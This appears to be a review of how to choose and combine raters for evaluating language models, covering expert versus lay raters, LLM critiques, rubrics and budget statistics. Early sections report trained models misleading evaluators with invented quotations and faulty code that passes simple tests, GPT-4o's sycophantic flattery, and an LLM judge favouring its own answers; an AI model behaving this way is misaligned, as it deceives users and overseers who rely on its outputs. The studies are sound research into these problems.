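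Wen and colleagues recruited people experienced in the task to judge the answers. For the reading questions, they recruited 35 native English speakers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. These judges could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

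Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that their evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' judgements (0.63).

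| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

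Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but after training, evaluators approved 24.1 percentage points more of the wrong answers in the first row and 18.3 points more of the wrong programs. Their judgements in the first row were then wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The published figures suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more approving in general. If the models were correct exactly as often as before, we can use the last two columns to calculate how approval changed for right and wrong answers separately. As a share of all answers, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 percentage points in the three rows, while approved right answers changed by −4.8, +1.0 and about 0 points. The extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers, whereas a general rise would have increased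 approval of right answers too.

Training had changed the wrong answers in ways that explain this. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case, it made up quotations with statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model's code also became harder to read. Its faulty programs often passed all of the evaluators' tests, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first one.

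### Expertise, time or access

Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not vary the evaluators' skill. Their experiment therefore can't show how much a lack of expertise contributed, but its set-up gives some clues.

For the reading questions, lack of time is the more likely problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. The questions had reliable answers only because several people had earlier worked on them without a time limit.

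Access to the text may also have contributed, by affecting the reward. The judgements of arguments came from a debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges had unlimited time but could not read the passage. A model trained on such judgements learns what convinces people who can't check the arguments against the passage.

In programming, the evaluators had relevant training and ran the code, but they still approved many more faulty programs from the trained model. This happened even though they spent slightly longer on each of its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. More skilled programmers might have written harder tests and caught more faults. However, this part of the experiment is only indirect evidence about training on human ratings, because the reward came from a pair of automatic tests.

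The reading experiment may also exaggerate how strongly training favours persuasion over correctness. It used a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which can normally process only 4,096 tokens at once, and the average passage is longer than that. A model that can't see the whole passage has limited ability to become more correct, so arguing better is the easier way to get a higher reward. However, Wen and colleagues report that training directly on correctness did improve correctness, and that the resulting models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused at least part of the effect.

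### A reward from users' thumbs

A related problem has occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In a statement on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

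Before the launch, users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

These testers had experience judging how models behave, which is closer to practice in rating than to knowledge of a subject such as medicine. They noticed a fault in the model's manner, while the earlier studies are mostly about facts. OpenAI also made several changes in the same update, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

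## Choosing, assisting and combining raters

When users and expert testers disagreed about GPT-4o, OpenAI followed the users. Anyone who organises ratings faces similar choices, usually on a limited budget. They can hire specialists, assist non-specialists, use an LLM judge, or combine these.

### Critiques from a language model

In autumn 2023, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues gave raters critiques written by GPT-4 to help them judge seven language models' answers to 300 questions about climate change (*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, 2024). The raters had a relevant education and had passed an admission test. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence critique of each answer for each of eight criteria, four on presentation, such as clarity and tone, and four on content. For the content criteria, it also received passages from Wikipedia and had to quote them word for word to support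 its objections.

GPT-4's own answers went to three groups of raters, who differed in their experience of the critiques:

| Average score for GPT-4's answers | Critiques shown | Not shown, but seen in earlier work | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 3.86 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | 3.13 | 3.43 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 3.30 | 4.32 |
| Treatment of uncertainty | 2.21 | 2.78 | 3.38 |

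Lower scores are not necessarily better. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to express its disagreement with the claim that the answer was good, and to write "No Critique" only if it fully agreed. A rater who trusted such a critic would mark down sound answers along with faulty ones. Completeness scores fell the most, and the researchers had asked the models for only three or four sentences, so the critic could always find something missing. With the critiques, raters marked GPT-4's answers as lacking detail 61% of the time and as containing incorrect information 4% of the time.

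Bulian and colleagues also wrote 30 examples that each contained a particular fault. A majority of three raters caught the fault in 23 examples (77%) with the critiques and 18 (60%) without them. This difference could be due to chance. Every example had a fault, so the test can't show how often the critiques led raters to reject a good answer. The critiques may have made raters better at telling faulty answers from good ones, stricter, or both.

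Most of the drop in accuracy scores (0.63 of 0.82 points) also appeared among raters who had seen critiques only in earlier work. They may have learned what to look for, or that low scores were normal. Raters who found a critique unhelpful gave higher scores, which Bulian and colleagues take as a sign that raters thought critically about the critiques. This shows that raters sometimes rejected critiques, but the ones they rejected may have been correct. The researchers also warn that a false critique could convince a rater.

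### Evidence without a verdict

Help can also consist of source material alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ten kinds of help on a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had careful raters establish which were accurate. Crowdworkers then judged the sentences using web search. An AI system also judged them and reported its confidence.

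| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority of several crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with crowdworkers for the sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers who also saw the AI system's evidence | 91.3% |

The AI system was more accurate than the crowd overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it got 60.5% right and the crowd got 71.3%. If the same 280 sentences account for the last row, crowdworkers who saw the evidence must have got about 85% of them right.

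When crowdworkers saw the AI system's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much and made mistakes by following it. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the system was right and no worse where it was wrong.

Some of the gain from combining people and AI may be luck, because Jain and colleagues picked the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences. As the crowdworkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the verdicts and explanations made their judgements worse. Anyone who uses assisted raters for months would have to keep checking whether the assistance still improves their judgements.

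Jain and colleagues cite related work on critiques in which CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Another study they cite found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to commit to a judgement before seeing it. It would be easy to add this step to a rating form.

Evidence probably helps most with facts that people can look up. A quotation from Actrapid's official label will settle whether the drug is insulin. Quoted evidence is less likely to help a lay rater decide whether an explanation of a trial's statistics is sound, because the rater would also have to understand the source.

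### Rubrics and comparisons

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics, which list criteria for raters to apply one at a time, were much less useful than pairwise comparisons for ranking legal answers. They had a language model write answers of three intended levels of quality for 30 real legal tasks. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 scores with detailed rubrics and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons. The order from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from the rubric scores.

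Single comparisons favoured the better answer only about 67% of the time, so they were far less reliable than 0.908 suggests. The ranking was good because it pooled about 51 comparisons per task. But there were just as many rubric scores, so the number of judgements can't explain the gap between the two methods. The rubrics may have rewarded qualities that the researchers didn't vary when they created the three levels.

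Rubrics may still be useful for finding particular faults. For example, more experts noticed made-up citation details once they had a list of possible errors. Such a list can help raters notice faults they weren't looking for, but they have to judge for themselves how much those faults should count.

A rubric that anyone can use may also leave out correctness. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) assesses explanations through a series of yes-or-no questions meant to be "simple enough for anyone to use". The rater checks whether the explanation states a choice and gives a reason, then whether it is grammatical, concise and coherent, among other qualities. If it offers evidence, the rater judges whether that evidence is plausible. The eight qualities don't include truth, so a false explanation with plausible evidence could pass every check.

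### Who should write the criteria

Specialists can write criteria for others to apply instead of rating every answer themselves. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for answers in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The lay users had previously consulted a dietitian or had help from a tutor. All of them wrote some criteria after reading only the request, then revised them or added more after seeing three answers.

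For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required products with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion was "a detailed assessment and potential impact of added sugars", which mostly repeats the request. Someone with no training in nutrition could apply the dietitian's criterion, but would need to know the subject to apply the model's.

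The models' requirements sometimes contradicted those of the specialists. In one case, a model required answers to explain the glycaemic index (a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar), while a dietitian wanted them to avoid the term. In another, a model required a hint to list all the next steps, while a teacher wanted it to stop after the first so that the student could continue alone.

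Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users put more emphasis on layout and ease of understanding. Their counts support this for the criteria people wrote before seeing any answers, but are mixed for those written afterwards. In nutrition, the dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether the answer was understandable, while the lay users averaged 0.6. After seeing the answers, the dietitians averaged 4.2 and the lay users 1.8. The dietitians cared about clarity too, but seem to have thought of it only once they had a text to read. In mathematics teaching, the lay users still wrote more of these criteria than the teachers (an average of 1.2 against 0.2). After seeing the answers, specialists and lay users in both fields wrote almost the same number of criteria about layout. No lay user wrote a criterion about the safety of a diet at either stage, while the dietitians averaged 1.2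 before seeing the answers and 2.0 after.

The researchers recommend that specialists write criteria before they see any answers, so that the answers don't influence what they look for. They suggest collecting lay users' criteria later, while those users try out the system, and having models do simple checks, such as whether the answer covers everything in the request. This is sensible, but they didn't test whether the resulting criteria lead to more accurate ratings.

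A related method has a language model apply the specialists' criteria. For *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model listed what specialists look for in each of seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis, and one specialist per task corrected the list. GPT-4o then split each explanation into claims and scored each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well it matched the list. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk. A claim that a patient is at risk because they are 72 would get a 1, while the same claim about a patient aged 37 might get a 0.5.

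This method takes very little of the specialists' time, but the result depends heavily on one person's list and on how well GPT-4o applies it. Havaldar and colleagues had doctoral students in machine learning check GPT-4o's scores, and the students accepted about 92% of them. However, the students agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.41), and judging whether a claim fits a surgeon's or a cardiologist's criterion requires some of the specialist knowledge that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

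Letting models write the criteria as well seems to be worse. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that LLM judges chose the better answer less often with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people, and that more computing time did not close the gap. The development team in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) combined specialists' criteria, their own judgement and an LLM judge, and found that the judge's scores were sometimes inconsistent. They kept trying criteria to find those that separated the models they were comparing. This is risky because a criterion that rewards style can separate two models very well.

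### Language models in place of specialists

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test of whether LLM judges can replace medical specialists altogether. In June 2026, 149 American physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to 620 questions from physicians who had used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

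Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and compared two answers without knowing where they came from. They judged the answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. No fixed panel rated every question, and each question received 1.9 ratings on average. In the main analysis, the physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria.

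The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. Feng and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau, and averaged the result over the five criteria. Four systems make six pairs, or 30 pairs over five criteria. If there were no ties, the averages imply the counts in the last column:

| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the same order as the physicians' |
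|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models together | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

Guessing would put about 15 pairs in the right order. GPT-5.5 did worse, partly because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. It can't have agreed with the physicians on the best system for every criterion, although Feng and colleagues say that the judges generally did. A judge that put OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, would have at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau could not be negative.

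Nobody had established which answers were correct, so these correlations show disagreement with specialists, which isn't always error. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that ranked them the other way around wasn't clearly wrong. Length may also have influenced the physicians. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and in those it lost on accuracy more often than it won, by 23 percentage points. When its answer was longer, it won and lost about equally often. Longer answers may have contained more correct information, or the physicians may have taken length as a sign of quality.

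The physicians were also a small, self-selected group, since only 1.2% of the 12,000 invited completed the survey. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid them, although none of the researchers has ties to the company and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Feng and colleagues discuss another study that reached the opposite conclusion, in which 12 physicians scored answers one at a time with rubrics and rated general-purpose models higher than specialised tools. Even with specialist raters, studies can reach different conclusions if their questions and rating formats differ.

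In their study of dietitians and psychologists, Szymanski and colleagues suggested using LLM judges to eliminate the worst models, so that specialists judge only the best ones. Feng's results are a reason for caution, because the LLM judges disagreed with the physicians mostly about the lower rankings. GPT-5.5 might have kept itself and eliminated a model that the physicians preferred.

Telling a judge to act as a specialist doesn't reliably improve its agreement with specialists either. In Szymanski's study, this instruction slightly raised the judge's overall agreement with psychologists, but agreement on clarity, measured on about ten pairs of answers, fell from 70% to 40%.

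### How much accuracy a budget buys

Non-specialists are cheap, so an organiser can average many more of their ratings, though this leaves any error that the whole group shares. Suppose that each rater's score equals the answer's true quality plus a bias $b$, which everyone in the group shares, plus an individual error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the individual errors are independent, the average of $n$ raters has an expected squared error of

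$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Let the variance be 1 for both groups. A specialist costs 20 units and has a bias of 0.1, and a non-specialist costs 1 unit and has a bias of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the better choice depends on the budget for each answer:

| Budget | Specialists | Their squared error | Non-specialists | Their squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.010 | 20 | 0.300 |
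| 40 | 2 | 0.510 | 40 | 0.275 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.260 | 80 | 0.263 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.110 | 200 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.030 | 1,000 | 0.251 |

The two groups have equal error when $0.01 + 20/B = 0.25 + 1/B$, which gives a budget $B$ of about 79 units. Non-specialists are better on smaller budgets, because the judgements of one or two specialists vary too much. Specialists are better on larger budgets, and no number of non-specialists can bring the error below 0.25.

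This calculation applies to the score of a single answer. When people compare two models, what matters is the difference between the biases:

$$(q_A + b_A) - (q_B + b_B) = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If non-specialists add half a point for polish and both models are equally polished, the half points cancel. The crowd is then the better choice at any budget, because it has twenty times as many raters and no remaining bias. This often applies when a developer compares two versions of the same model. But if model A is polished and model B is plain, A keeps its extra half point however many people rate the explanations.

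Missed errors don't cancel this way, because they help whichever model makes more of them. Suppose A's answer is polished but contains an error that deserves a one-point deduction, and 30% of non-specialists notice it. If non-specialists add an average of 0.5 points for polish and deduct an average of 0.3 for the error, the wrong answer comes out 0.2 points ahead. Adding more raters would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong result.

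Large panels also help less when individual errors are correlated, as happens when the same ambiguous sentence misleads several people. If any two raters' errors correlate at $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 100 raters are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 5. This may be why combining three LLM judges in Feng's study produced a worse ranking than Claude or Gemini did alone. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, combining them should have cancelled some of those mistakes.

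Errors that are specific to one answer tend to average out over many answers. For scoring a model, one or two raters on each of many answers are therefore usually better than a large panel on a few. A large panel is useful when the verdict on a particular answer matters.

### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few specialist ones

An organiser can also buy both kinds of rating and use the specialists' ratings to measure the non-specialists' bias. Suppose non-specialists rate 2,000 of a model's answers and give them an average of 4.1. Both groups then rate another 100 randomly chosen answers, and the non-specialists average 4.0 while the specialists average 3.4. The non-specialists are 0.6 points too generous by the specialists' standard, so the corrected estimate for the model is $4.1 - 0.6 = 3.5$.

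Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, because the cheap ratings act as predictions of the expensive ones. If both kinds of rating have variance 1 and correlate at $\rho$ across answers, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{2 - 2\rho}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the 2,000 answers with only cheap ratings and $n$ is the 100 with both. With $\rho = 0.8$, this is $\sqrt{0.0005 + 0.004}$, or about 0.067. The 100 specialist ratings alone would give 0.100.

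The method works badly if the two groups disagree about which answers are better. The correction then adds more noise than the cheap ratings remove, and below a correlation of about 0.5 the result is worse than using the specialists alone. A weighted version avoids this by multiplying the cheap ratings by $\rho/(1 + n/N)$, so they count for less when they are less informative:

| Correlation between the groups' ratings | Specialists alone | Unweighted correction | Weighted correction |
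|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.037 |

The saving also depends on the price of non-specialist ratings. At the earlier prices, the 2,100 non-specialist and 100 specialist ratings would cost 4,100 units. The same money would buy 205 specialist ratings, with a standard error of 0.070, only slightly higher than the 0.067 for the combined ratings. Having both groups rate 145 answers and non-specialists rate another 1,055 would cost the same and lower the standard error to 0.061.

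LLM judges are better used with this method than as replacements for specialists, because their ratings cost little and the correction removes their average bias. But a judge's bias can differ between the models it rates. If GPT-5.5 rates its own answers too highly, a single correction for all models would leave it with an advantage over the other models. Specialists would have to rate a random sample of each model's answers so that each model gets its own correction.

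The sample has to be random because the gap between the groups may be larger on difficult answers. Jain's method sends the least certain cases to people instead, because it aims to get more individual verdicts right. The correction only brings the average closer to what specialists would have said, including any bias they share.

### Matching raters to the task

The recommendations below follow from these calculations and the studies in earlier sections. Nobody has tested them as a complete procedure, and the right number of raters depends on prices, biases and correlations that an organiser would have to estimate in a small trial. Raters comparing explanations from different sources should not know which source produced each one.

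| Purpose | Main criterion | Stakes | Raters and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two versions of a model with the same style | Readability, tone, general preference | Low | Many non-specialists, who compare pairs of answers to many different questions |
| Compare models with different styles | Correctness | Moderate | Non-specialists or an LLM judge for most answers, and specialists for a random sample from each model, with a weighted correction |
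| Check facts that people can look up | Correctness | Moderate | Non-specialists with source documents but no AI verdict, and specialists for disputed cases |
| Choose an explanation for beginners | Clarity | Low to moderate | Specialists to check correctness, then beginners, who take a test on the content |
| Write advice for patients or clients | Usefulness and correctness | High | Intended readers for usefulness, and specialists for correctness |
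| Approve a model for medical, legal or engineering use | Correctness and dangerous omissions | High | Several specialists in the exact field, who work separately and give reasons that others can check |
| Verify a proof or a program | Correctness | Any | A proof checker or thorough tests, and a specialist to confirm that these check the right thing |
| Train a model on ratings | Correctness | High, because training can exploit errors that raters miss | Known answers where possible, otherwise specialists with enough time and access to the sources, and regular checks on new answers |
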